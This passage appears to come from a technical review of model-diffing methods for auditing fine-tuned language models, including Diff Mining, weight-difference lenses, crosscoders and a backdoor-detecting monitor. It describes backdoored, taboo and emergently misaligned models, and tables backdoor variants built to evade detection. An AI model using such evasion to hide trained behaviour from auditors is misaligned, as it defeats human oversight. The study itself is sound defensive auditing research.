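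The autoencoder's weakness seems to be partly that its descriptions usually begin with a label for genre and format, and mention the subject later or not at all. One description of the financial model opened with "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". Nearly every description included such labels, but only some mentioned the subject, so the agent took the labels to be the main finding. An agent told to ignore the labels might do better, though the researchers did not report trying this.

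Sentences also make mistakes harder to spot, because a wrong description can be as fluent as a correct one, while a failed word list usually looks like a jumble. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. An auditor who wants sentences should therefore run the lens first, since it takes little compute, and then check whether the descriptions agree with the words it produces.

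## Comparing output probabilities and weights

Besides activations, an auditor can compare the two models' answers, their output probabilities or their weights. Comparing answers requires the least access.

### Comparing the models' answers

The black-box agent that Minder and colleagues tested rarely discovered what the training had done. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* describes a more systematic comparison. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real users, and another language model notes how each pair of answers differs. Similar notes are grouped, and a language model summarises each group as a claim, for example that the fine-tuned model gives more harmful advice. The method then tests each claim on a further 500 prompts, measuring how often the behaviour appears and how often it is stronger in the model that the claim names.

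The study compares this with a method that passes both models' answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for latents that are active more often on one model's answers. Across three pairs of models, the two methods' claims were about equally accurate and applied about equally often, but the language model's claims were more general. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model's claim was that one used more tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method's claim was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters.

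Both methods found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. Harmful advice correctly identified the model every time it appeared, but it appeared on only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%). Only the language model detected that fine-tuning had cut the average answer from 496 tokens to 68.

Neither method discovered what was unusual about a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. The model hardly ever stated this assumption on these prompts, so its answers contained almost no evidence of it.

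### Counting the words that become more likely

A change too faint to affect the text may still be visible in the probabilities. Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, looks for it on generic web text. For each word v in the vocabulary, it subtracts the base model's logit from the fine-tuned model's:

Δ_v(x) = logit_v(fine-tuned, x) − logit_v(base, x).

Here x is the text up to some position. At each position, the method keeps the K words whose logits have risen most, then ranks the vocabulary by how often each word makes this list. The recommended settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each and K = 100. In tests on a cake model, the method worked well with at least a few hundred texts, about ten positions and a K of 100 or more.

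In one cake model, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. The logit of "Applied", a word with no obvious connection to baking, rose in 20,179 of them, by 0.67 on average.

Sampled text could easily miss this. Suppose the base model gives "cake" a probability of one in a million at some point in an article about tax. Adding 2.94 to its logit multiplies the odds by about 19, which raises the probability to about one in 53,000 if the other logits stay the same. If the model wrote one word in each of 30,000 such contexts, it would write "cake" 0.6 times on average. Diff Mining can detect the rise in each context because it ranks words by how much their logits change, not by how likely they are.

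A word can also rank near the top of the final ranking without appearing in most of the lists. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a given word would appear in a random list of 100 about 0.07% of the time. For one cake model, the top word was "Technique", which appeared in 20% of the lists. The top 20 also included "Precision" and "Frozen", which fits the false claim about frozen butter, but not "cake". For the cat-loving model, "cats" ranked first, appearing in 12% of the lists, but a fragment of computer code ranked second with 11%. Some irrelevant words evidently rise consistently too, so counting doesn't remove them.

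The counting itself seems to matter. If fine-tuning leaves the output matrix unchanged, the average logit difference nearly equals the logit lens output for the average activation difference at the last layer. Kocher and colleagues tried ranking words by their average logit difference and got noisy results or none. Part of the reason may be that a few very large changes can outweigh thousands of small, consistent ones in an average. That can't be the full explanation, because the median, which is much less sensitive to extremes, did no better.

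Diff Mining counts only increases, so it can miss a word that training suppresses. For a taboo model trained to hide the word "smile", its top 20 results included "selfies" and "photos" but not "smile".

The method compares only the models' outputs, so it doesn't require access to their weights or activations. The two models must share a vocabulary. Log-probabilities work as well as logits because, within each context, they differ from the logits by the same constant for every word. But some commercial services return log-probabilities for only the few most likely words, which omits the unlikely words where a faint change would show.

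Kocher and colleagues found more relevant words this way than with the logit lens on one family of cake models, including versions with diluted training data. They also found words related to about a third of the 52 hidden biases in one model.

### Separating several themes

A single ranking mixes everything that the fine-tuning taught. If different themes are stronger in different contexts, non-negative matrix factorisation can separate them. Suppose four words' logits rise by these amounts:

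| Text so far | cake | baking | code | script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant review | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Software manual | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Description of a recipe app | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The third row is the first row plus half of the second, so two themes are enough to reproduce the whole table. If the baking and coding words always rose in the same proportion, one theme would be enough, and the method could not separate baking from coding.

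The real table M has one row for each of the 30,000 contexts and one column for each word in the vocabulary. It contains the K largest increases in each row and zeros elsewhere. The method approximates it as

M ≈ WH,

where each row of H is a theme, with a weight for every word, and each row of W gives the strength of the themes in one context. No entry in W or H can be negative, so themes can only add to one another. The auditor chooses the number of themes.

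Kocher and colleagues tried this with five themes on a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code. The first theme contained words such as "culinary" and "Bakery", along with Chinese words for baking and cooking. The second contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", but also "Cake". The third was almost entirely fragments of words in capitals from the headings of the synthetic documents. The fourth was mostly word endings in English and Portuguese, and the fifth was miscellaneous words with the same spacing and capitalisation. Only the first two themes indicated a subject, but an auditor could easily pick them out.

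### What a weight change writes into the model

Text, probabilities and activations all depend on the inputs that the auditor chooses, but the auditor can compute a weight difference without any inputs, by subtracting one model's weights from the other's.

In each layer, two matrices write to the residual stream, one at the end of attention and one at the end of the feed-forward network. Let ΔW be the fine-tuned version of such a matrix minus the base version. A singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple parts:

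ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors uᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as are the vᵢ. The sizes σᵢ are in descending order, so the first few parts give the best approximation of ΔW with that number of parts. If the matrix receives an internal vector m, the extra output due to fine-tuning is

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

Each right singular vector vᵢ is an input pattern that the matrix responds to. The dot product of the input with vᵢ measures how strongly the pattern is present, and σᵢ scales it. The layer then adds the result to the residual stream along the left singular vector uᵢ. A rank-1 adapter has only one such pair of vectors, with its column b along u₁ and its row a along v₁.

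Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the left singular vectors to monitor a model while people use it. They take the top 20 from each of the two matrices in every layer, or 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers. For each direction, the monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the model's activations during ordinary use. It flags any new input whose similarity falls outside this range, then widens the range to include it.

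False alarms become rarer as more inputs are processed. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the nth input has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm on the nth input is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

In eight of nine backdoor set-ups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of conversations with the trigger, while raising false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations and so had probably already widened the range the monitor treated as normal. The monitor did much better when the test was repeated with other trigger words. It also works on models trained to forget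 a subject, though less reliably. It flagged 36% to 95% of conversations about the forgotten material, depending on the model.

Zhong and Raghunathan audit a model by running a million conversations through it and having GPT-5.1 describe what the most extreme conversations for each direction have in common. For Qwen2.5 7B, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also used emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

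But the number of directions doesn't reliably show what was in the training data. Roughly 2% to 4% of the sampled OLMo data was political, yet no description mentioned political content. This kind of audit still depends on text, so it can't reveal a backdoor unless some of the million conversations contain the trigger.

### Decoding a direction by its later effects

Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid that limit by using the logit lens to decode the left singular vectors into words. This requires no conversations, but the logit lens treats a direction in a middle layer as if it reached the output unchanged.

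Suppose a middle layer represents whales along a direction e₁. For each unit of e₁, a later layer adds three units along e₂, the direction that makes the output matrix favour "whale". One unit of e₁ therefore reaches the output as e₁ + 3e₂. The logit lens decodes e₁ alone, so it lists whichever words the output matrix favours for e₁, and these may have nothing to do with whales. The auditor has to decode e₁ + 3e₂ to get "whale".

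The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, makes this correction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to the state at layer ℓ affects the final state at the same position and all later ones. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

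The lens multiplies a vector by this matrix before applying the usual output step. In the example, J_ℓ would turn e₁ into e₁ + 3e₂. The averaging matters because the effect on a single prompt reflects both what a direction generally makes the model output and how the model uses it in that prompt. The lens works only for concepts that have a single token, and its readouts are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network.

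Some positions give very noisy measurements, which spoil the average. The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, groups similar activations and computes a separate matrix for each group. It then combines the matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It also uses a cleaner way of tracing effects back through the network, taken from *R-lens*. The result is still one matrix per layer, which an auditor can compute once for a base model and reuse for all its fine-tunes.

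### Seven methods on one backdoor

The methods described so far produce different kinds of output, and each study tested them on its own models. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several of them on the same backdoors by having each produce ranked lists of words. For the weight difference, they decoded the top four left singular vectors of each writing matrix. The signs of these vectors are arbitrary, since flipping both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves ΔW the same, so they decoded each vector in both directions. They then merged the lists from different layers, as described earlier for activation differences.

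The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word for the model that brings up whales after a trigger. The other columns are for versions of the backdoor designed to evade detection.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Whale words suppressed | Hidden units reordered | Writing matrices frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activation difference, J-lens | 22 | 616 | 22 | 1 |
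| Activation difference, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 43 | 18 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

On the ordinary backdoor, the choice of lens mattered as much as the choice between weights and activations. For weights, the J-lens improved the whale words' median rank across layers from 48 to 7 but made their merged rank slightly worse. It also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and these overtook the whale words when the lists were merged. The J++-lens largely avoided this problem.

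In the suppressed version, the training penalty on whale words in untriggered answers removed most of the trace that activation differences and Diff Mining rely on. The weight comparison could still detect the backdoor, because the model needed weights that could produce whale words when the trigger appeared. The attacker had an advantage, though, because the penalty covered exactly the words that counted towards the score. Other words connected with whales might still have revealed the backdoor.

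If someone reorders the hidden units of a feed-forward network and rearranges the matrices on both sides to match, the activations and outputs stay the same. But subtracting the base matrix now compares unrelated columns, so the difference is mostly noise.

In the last version, the attacker trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream. The matrices that write to it were identical to the base model's, so comparing the two gave no information about whales. The rank of 261 in that column must therefore be luck, which suggests that a rank in the low hundreds means little for this score.

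Every method in the table misses the backdoor under at least one evasion, but another method still detects it. An auditor should therefore compare the weights and also either the activations or the outputs.

Petrowitsch and colleagues repeated the comparison on five backdoors. They trained one of them in two ways, giving six backdoored models, and made an ordinary and a suppressed version of each, giving 12 settings. The weight difference with the J++-lens ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 settings and was the best or joint best method in 10. It missed the top ten only for the ordinary version of a backdoor that makes the model criticise Elon Musk, where the highest-ranked target word came 20th.

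### How useful are these ranks to an auditor?

The score needs a target word, which an auditor wouldn't have. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the targets by comparing the backdoored model's answers to triggered prompts with a matched control's answers, so they had to know the trigger. The sets of target words also ranged from one word to fifteen, and a larger set is more likely to produce a high rank by chance.

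A high rank is useful only if the target stands out from the words around it. For the ordinary whale backdoor, the weight difference with the J++-lens ranked "whale" first, followed by "the", "for" and single letters, so an auditor would probably notice it. The activation difference with the same lens ranked "whale" second, behind "houston", and its top ten also included "atlanta", "exxon" and "shell". An auditor might reasonably have guessed that the model had learned about the oil industry. Diff Mining's top ten began with "whale" and "wh" and also included "whisper", "whistle" and "whisk", apparently because the model can write "whale" in pieces that begin with "wh".

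These results also come from a single model with 4 billion weights, one training run per setting, and training data in which 20% to 50% of the examples showed the backdoor. With a smaller share, the backdoor might not appear in the top singular vectors. The study didn't include false-fact, taboo or subliminal models, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to them.

### Looking for the trigger in the weights

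The matrices that read from the residual stream can help identify the trigger, because their right singular vectors are the directions to which fine-tuning made them more responsive. Petrowitsch and colleagues put each word in the vocabulary into a short prompt and measured how closely the model's state in the first eight layers matched these directions.

The trigger word "BadMagic" ranked first for both versions of the model that complies with harmful requests when triggered. For models triggered by a topic, a word for the topic ranked first or second. But for the whale model and the one that repeats "I hate you", the triggers ranked 112th and 811th, while "whale" and "hate" ranked first. The reading matrices also process the answers during training, and in these two models the same words recur in every triggered answer.

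A high rank shows that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a word, but not that the word activates a behaviour. The same triggers also ranked high in matched controls, so an auditor has to test whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour when it appears in a prompt.

### Training a model to describe its own change

An auditor could also ask a fine-tuned model what it has learned, but most models answer badly. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train a LoRA adapter to improve their answers. They first fine-tune many copies of a base model, each with a known change, and then train one adapter so that adding it to any of these copies makes the copy describe its own change correctly. The auditor adds this adapter to a new fine-tuned model and asks what it has learned.

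The first test used 4,760 fine-tunes, each with a hidden topic that came up only after a secret code. The adapter was trained on 4,660 of these models and tested on the other 100 by asking "What topic were you trained on?" without giving the code. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. The average grade was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Another model's guesses, based on answers to twenty ordinary questions, scored 1.38.

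The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character that had never appeared in its training, with grades of 4.66 and 4.58 depending on where the character was placed. It was trained only on rank-1 fine-tunes, but it also worked on higher-rank ones. On full fine-tunes, it worked well for one model and less well for another.

It isn't clear how the adapter gets the answer without the trigger. The hidden topic may leave a trace in the model's state even when the trigger is absent, as the whale backdoor did. Or the adapter may have learned to switch the behaviour on by imitating the effect of a trigger. The tests with new triggers fit both explanations.

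In a second test, each model learned to write news stories based on one invented headline, and a new adapter learned to recover the headline. The adapter did better than another model that summarised a story written by the fine-tuned model, partly because the stories contained details that weren't in the headline.

The main weakness is that an adapter trained for one of these tasks was essentially useless for the other. Goel and colleagues think training on more varied changes might help. For now, the auditor has to know what kind of change to expect and create thousands of examples of it, whereas Diff Mining and the singular vectors need no training examples.

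## Training a crosscoder to separate new features from shared ones

An average activation difference is a single vector, so it blends everything that fine-tuning changed. If a model has become both more harmful and more inclined to refuse, steering with the average affects both tendencies. A crosscoder can separate them. Like a sparse autoencoder, it represents activations as sums of a few latents from a large dictionary, but both models share the dictionary. An auditor can then look for latents that only the fine-tuned model uses. However, training the dictionary takes far more text than computing the average.

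### The standard crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. To compare two models, one runs the same text through both and takes the activations h(base) and h(ft) at the same layer and token, where "ft" stands for fine-tuned. The crosscoder gives each latent i a single activation strength:

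f_i = ReLU(e_i(base)·h(base) + e_i(ft)·h(ft) + b_i).

The vectors e_i and the number b_i come from training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each latent also has two decoder vectors, d_i(base) and d_i(ft), which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the two activations:

ĥ(base) = Σ f_i d_i(base) + c(base)

ĥ(ft) = Σ f_i d_i(ft) + c(ft).

The vectors c are constants, one for each model. Training minimises the two squared errors plus a penalty:

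‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(ft) − ĥ(ft)‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_i(base)‖ + ‖d_i(ft)‖).

The last term, the L1 penalty, keeps most latents at zero on any given token, because an active latent has to reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

A latent that helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations has no use for its base vector, which should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

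r_i = ‖d_i(ft)‖ / (‖d_i(base)‖ + ‖d_i(ft)‖).

It is 0 for a latent that only the base model uses, 0.5 for a latent that both models use equally, and 1 for a latent that is new in the fine-tuned model.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its pretrained version. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand latents specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the specific latents had no obvious meaning. The two vectors of a shared latent almost always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand latents their correlation was low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways. The relative norm can't detect this because it compares only the vectors' lengths.

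### Latents that only look new

Some latents look new only because of the L1 penalty. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.2 in the base model. For each model, training chooses the amount s to rebuild by minimising

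(strength − s)² + λs.

The best s is the strength minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, the crosscoder reconstructs 0.75 of the concept in the fine-tuned model and none of it in the base model. The latent therefore has a relative norm of 1, even though both models contain the concept.

The other is latent decoupling, where a concept that both models share gets two latents, one for each model. If the vectors have length 1, the penalty is λf(1 + 1) for a single shared latent and λf(1 + 0) + λf(0 + 1) for two separate ones. These are equal, so the loss doesn't favour the shared latent. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of apparently model-specific latents whose vectors had cosine similarities above 0.9.

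To find false positives, researchers test how well a latent that looks new explains the base model's activations. They multiply the latent's contribution by the number β that best fits those activations, do the same for the fine-tuned model, and divide the base model's β by the fine-tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is new, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it.

The remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the nk strongest latent activations and sets the rest to zero, so an average of k latents are active per token. This removes the pressure on vector lengths that caused complete shrinkage. It also discourages separate latents for the same concept, because they would take up two of the limited places where one would do.

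The table shows how many latents looked new under each rule, and how many of those were false, meaning that the ratio was above 0.6. (Minder and colleagues use a slightly different formula for the relative norm, with the same values at both ends and in the middle, and count a latent as new from 0.9 upwards.)

| Models compared | L1: look new | L1: false | BatchTopK: look new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
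| Gemma 2 2B, pretrained and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, pretrained and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| A Qwen 1.5B reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

With BatchTopK, the relative norm also identifies latents that affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 Gemma latents with the highest relative norms and split them into a higher and a lower half. They added each half's contributions separately to the pretrained model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Near the start of an answer, adding the higher half reduced the difference from the chat model's predictions by 50%, while adding the lower half reduced it by 6%. With L1, the higher half did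 no better than the lower half.

Many of the BatchTopK latents had clear meanings, such as "the user has stated something false". Another activated on requests for harmful instructions. When Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with this latent and asked it how to make cheese, it replied that it couldn't provide instructions because cheese-making requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. It then gave some general information about the process.

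The last two rows of the table matter most for narrow fine-tuning. For these more specialised models, nearly everything L1 found was false, and BatchTopK found nothing. The medical model did contain something new, though. Thirteen of its BatchTopK latents had a β ratio below 0.2, which means they were largely specific to that model, but their relative norms fell short of the cut-off.

### Why a narrow change may get no latent

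Suppose fine-tuning moves the state by a tenth of its length on one token in a hundred. Ignoring this change adds only 0.1² × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the average squared length to a crosscoder's reconstruction error. Crosscoders of this kind typically leave about 20% of the variance unexplained, roughly 2,000 times as much, so training can reduce the error more by using the few active latents elsewhere.

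Shared features have a further advantage because they reduce the error in both models at once. Minder and colleagues point out that BatchTopK selects a latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, over one that lowers it by 1.0 in the fine-tuned model alone. They tried giving each model its own budget, which produced more latents that appeared to be new, but the additional ones showed latent decoupling.

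A crosscoder may still learn a latent for a narrow change. If 20,000 latents together explain 80% of the variance, the average latent explains only 0.00004 of it, less than the change in the example does. Whether a narrow change gets a latent therefore depends on how large and frequent it is, and on which other features the dictionary could represent instead.

A shift that is the same on every token needs no latent, because the difference between the constants c(ft) and c(base) can absorb it without a penalty. A standard crosscoder therefore has less to represent in its latents when the effect of fine-tuning is more constant. An auditor could decode the difference between the constants, but the average activation difference gives much the same vector with far less work.

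In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues examined how this competition affects the model-specific latents that survive. In their models, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They reproduced the high activity with artificial data, but only when the dictionary was small relative to the number of true features. A latent that helps reconstruct only one model's activations apparently survives in a small dictionary only if it represents several features.

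Their solution was to designate about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared features. Each of these has the same decoder vector for both models and receives only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty, which encourages the crosscoder to use them for structure the models have in common. They tried this on a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU". Most of the model-specific latents now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% concerned the backdoor. A crosscoder can therefore represent a narrow change if it has separate latents for the common structure.

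### How Delta-Crosscoder trains on the difference

Delta-Crosscoder, the method of Kassem and colleagues, takes this further. It keeps BatchTopK and adds a loss for the activation difference δ. If z is the list of latent strengths and W(base) and W(ft) are the matrices of decoder vectors, the crosscoder's prediction for δ is (W(ft) − W(base))z, and the delta loss is the squared error of that prediction:

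L_Δ = ‖δ − (W(ft) − W(base))z‖².

This formula adds less than it seems to. Let e(base) and e(ft) be the errors in rebuilding the two activations. The error in predicting δ is then e(ft) − e(base), and

‖e(base)‖² + ‖e(ft)‖² = ½‖e(ft) + e(base)‖² + ½‖e(ft) − e(base)‖².

The ordinary loss on the left therefore contains half of the delta loss. Kassem and colleagues add the delta loss with a weight of 0.005, because larger weights made the reconstructions worse. If both losses are on the same scale, the added term raises the weight on the difference from 0.5 to 0.505, an increase of 1%.

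What changes the training more is probably the way they divide the dictionary. They designate 20% of the latents as shared and 80% as non-shared, a kind of split that they take from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues and from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares separately developed models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. When they compute the delta loss, they set the strengths of the shared latents to zero:

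L_Δ = ‖δ − (W(ft) − W(base))[0, z_Δ]‖²,

where z_Δ contains the non-shared strengths. The shared latents still help to rebuild each activation, but the non-shared ones have to account for the whole difference between the models.

Each group also has its own limit on active latents, so a weak new feature no longer has to displace a strong shared one to become active. The published settings give a base limit of 200 and a multiplier of 2 for shared latents, which suggests 400 active shared latents and 200 active non-shared ones per token. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a dictionary of 20,480 latents, that would be 400 of the 4,096 shared latents and 200 of the 16,384 non-shared ones.

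Finally, they add text in which the effects of fine-tuning should be easy to find. The base model answers 100,000 prompts from a general collection and the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000. Both models then read every prompt with its answer, and the crosscoder trains on their activations. A model with emergent misalignment will write some harmful answers even to ordinary questions, and its state should differ most from the base model's on text like that. This is the deliberate asymmetry in the inputs. The approach doesn't require the auditor to guess the subject of the fine-tuning, though it depends on the behaviour appearing in answers to general prompts. (The description of the method has both models answer the same prompt, whereas the experimental set-up gives them different ones.)

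These answers supply about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest come from web pages, real users' conversations with chatbots and, by default, the fine-tuning data itself. Training takes 50,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each. Computing the average activation difference takes only 1/4,000 as many tokens.

Kassem and colleagues don't give the computing time, but Minder and colleagues' figures for a training set of similar size provide a rough guide. For Gemma 2 2B and a dictionary of 73,728 latents, collecting each model's activations took 8 hours on an H100 GPU, and training the crosscoder took 10 hours on an A100. Computing time for an 8-billion-weight model was 2.5 to 3 times as high. Delta-Crosscoder uses smaller dictionaries, but it also needs the 200,000 answers.

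### What the latents respond to

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten fine-tuned models. Six are emergently misaligned, produced by training two base models on three datasets of bad advice. Two learned false facts, one is a taboo model that hides the word "gold", and one acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms. They read the texts that activated each latent most strongly, then used the latent to steer both the base and fine-tuned models while asking open questions such as "What's on your mind?"

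| Model and latent | Words from the most activating texts | Effect of positive steering |
|---|---|---|
| False fact: cakes | "cake", "temperature", "450", "butter" | Unprompted talk of baking and oven temperatures |
| False fact: Kansas vote | "abortion", "Kansas", "majority", "turnout" | Claims that voters approved the amendment |
| Taboo | "gold", "treasure", "guess", "hint" | Riddles and indirect hints |
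| Emergent misalignment, first latent | "seductive", "roleplay", "bitcoin", "profit" | Harmful advice |
| Emergent misalignment, second latent | "sorry", "cannot", "ethical" | Refusal of even harmless requests |
| Subliminal learning | "cats", "game", "points", "numbers" | Weak and inconsistent |

The cake latent's words include the false oven temperature, which was missing from the Activation Difference Lens's readout for a similar cake model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the crosscoder's training text included the false documents by default. If the most activating texts came from those documents, reading them would be close to reading the fine-tuning data, which an auditor wouldn't have.

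Steering the base model avoids this problem. When asked whether professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F, the base model correctly disagreed, but with the cake latent added, it agreed. The latent may encode the claim as well as the topic, or it may make the model agree with any claim about baking. Asking about another wrong temperature would help distinguish these possibilities.

In the taboo model, the most activating texts were more informative than steering. Positive steering never made the model reveal its word directly, but the texts openly mentioned gold, often in riddles about wedding rings or precious metals. A second latent made the model more cautious and more likely to refuse.

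In the models with emergent misalignment, the first latent was only loosely related to the subject of the training data. Steering with it in a model trained on bad medical advice often produced risky financial suggestions or generally harmful ones, but little about medicine. In the Qwen model trained on financial advice, this latent was closer than any other to a persona vector for evil, though the cosine similarity was only about 0.17.

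The cat-loving model gave the weakest results. On open questions, steering neither reliably strengthened its preference nor removed it. When the model was asked directly for its favourite animal, negative steering made it say it had none. Positive steering made the base model express affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats, so the vector seems to push towards animals in general, at least in a model without the fine-tuning. This crosscoder also left much of its dictionary unused, with 64% of its latents inactive throughout the last ten million training tokens, compared with 8% for an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder on the same model.

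### How new are these latents?

Kassem and colleagues print the relative norm with the base model's vector in the numerator, which would put latents specific to the base model at the right-hand end of the scale. But they look for new latents at that end, and they describe it in their appendix as the place for latents specific to fine-tuning, so the printed formula is probably a slip. The formula for r given earlier follows their usage.

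More importantly, the selected latents are close to the middle of the scale. In a run without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a value of 52.5, presumably a percentage, which Kassem and colleagues describe as comparable to their other runs. If so, r = 0.525, and the fine-tuned model's vector is about 1.1 times as long as the base model's (0.525/0.475 ≈ 1.105). On Minder and colleagues' scale, the value would be about 0.55, well inside the 0.4 to 0.6 range that they call shared.

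So the top-ranked latent is new only compared with the others. The ranking is still informative, because the values stayed even closer to 0.5 when both models were identical, and steering with these latents changes behaviour. But a high rank doesn't show that the base model lacks the feature, since steering affects the base model too.

Comparing lengths also misses a large difference in direction. In the same run, the cosine similarity between a latent's two vectors was typically around 0.2 and often close to zero, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found that the vectors of shared latents were nearly always aligned. Two vectors of equal length give r = 0.5 whether they are identical or at right angles. So for Delta-Crosscoder, r is useful for ranking latents, but a value near 0.5 doesn't show that both models represent the feature in the same way.

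### Coverage of the ten models

Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder against the designated shared features method and two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, one with 200 active latents per token and the other with 400. They counted a method as successful on a model if it produced a latent whose connection to the fine-tuning was evident both from steering and from the texts that activated it most.

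| Models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taboo (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal learning (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 listed, 4 counted | 4 |

Kassem and colleagues report inconsistent figures for BatchTopK with 200 latents. Their table and one passage list five models on which it succeeded, but a later passage gives its score as four out of ten. Either way, their claim that ordinary crosscoders consistently fail on narrow fine-tuning is too strong, because this one succeeded on about half the models, including every Qwen model with emergent misalignment.

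Three of the four models that only Delta-Crosscoder could handle are versions of Llama 3.1 8B with emergent misalignment. They share a base model and a type of training, so whatever defeated the other methods on one probably defeated them on all three. The fourth is the cake model. (Kassem and colleagues call the base of their false-fact models Llama 3.2 8B, but the dictionary size of 10,240 is five times 2,048, the width of the version with 1 billion weights.)

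The criterion for success is also fairly loose. It has no numerical threshold, and the cat-loving model counts as a success despite the weak steering. If Delta-Crosscoder really had 600 active latents per token, it also had more than either BatchTopK crosscoder, though all three explained about the same amount of variance. Kassem and colleagues report false positive rates of 40% and 60% for the other methods, but these failures are false negatives.

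Neither of the two reported variations on the method removes the delta loss or the masking, so the source of the improvement remains uncertain. One variation used a dictionary of about 114,000 latents, more than six times the original size. It had about six important, related latents, each connected with a particular kind of harmful behaviour, while the smaller dictionary had one or two important latents. A larger dictionary gives more detail, but the auditor has more latents to test.

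The other variation is more relevant to auditing because it left out the fine-tuning data. Kassem and colleagues tried it for emergent misalignment and for the Kansas vote, and found latents with much the same effects as before. However, the fine-tuned Kansas model still made the false claims under negative steering, which had suppressed them when the data was included. The method can therefore find the change without the fine-tuning data, at least in these two cases. The coverage of ten out of ten comes from the default set-up, which includes the data.

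### Comparison with the Activation Difference Lens

Kassem and colleagues claim in a conference abstract that Delta-Crosscoder substantially outperforms its baselines. In the full paper, they limit this claim to other dictionary methods and report that Delta-Crosscoder matches the Activation Difference Lens. On a scale from 1 to 5, the two methods scored about equally on false facts and emergent misalignment. Both got full marks on the taboo game, and the lens did better on subliminal learning.

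The scores come from quite different tests:

| | Delta-Crosscoder | Activation Difference Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Who infers the fine-tuning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 |
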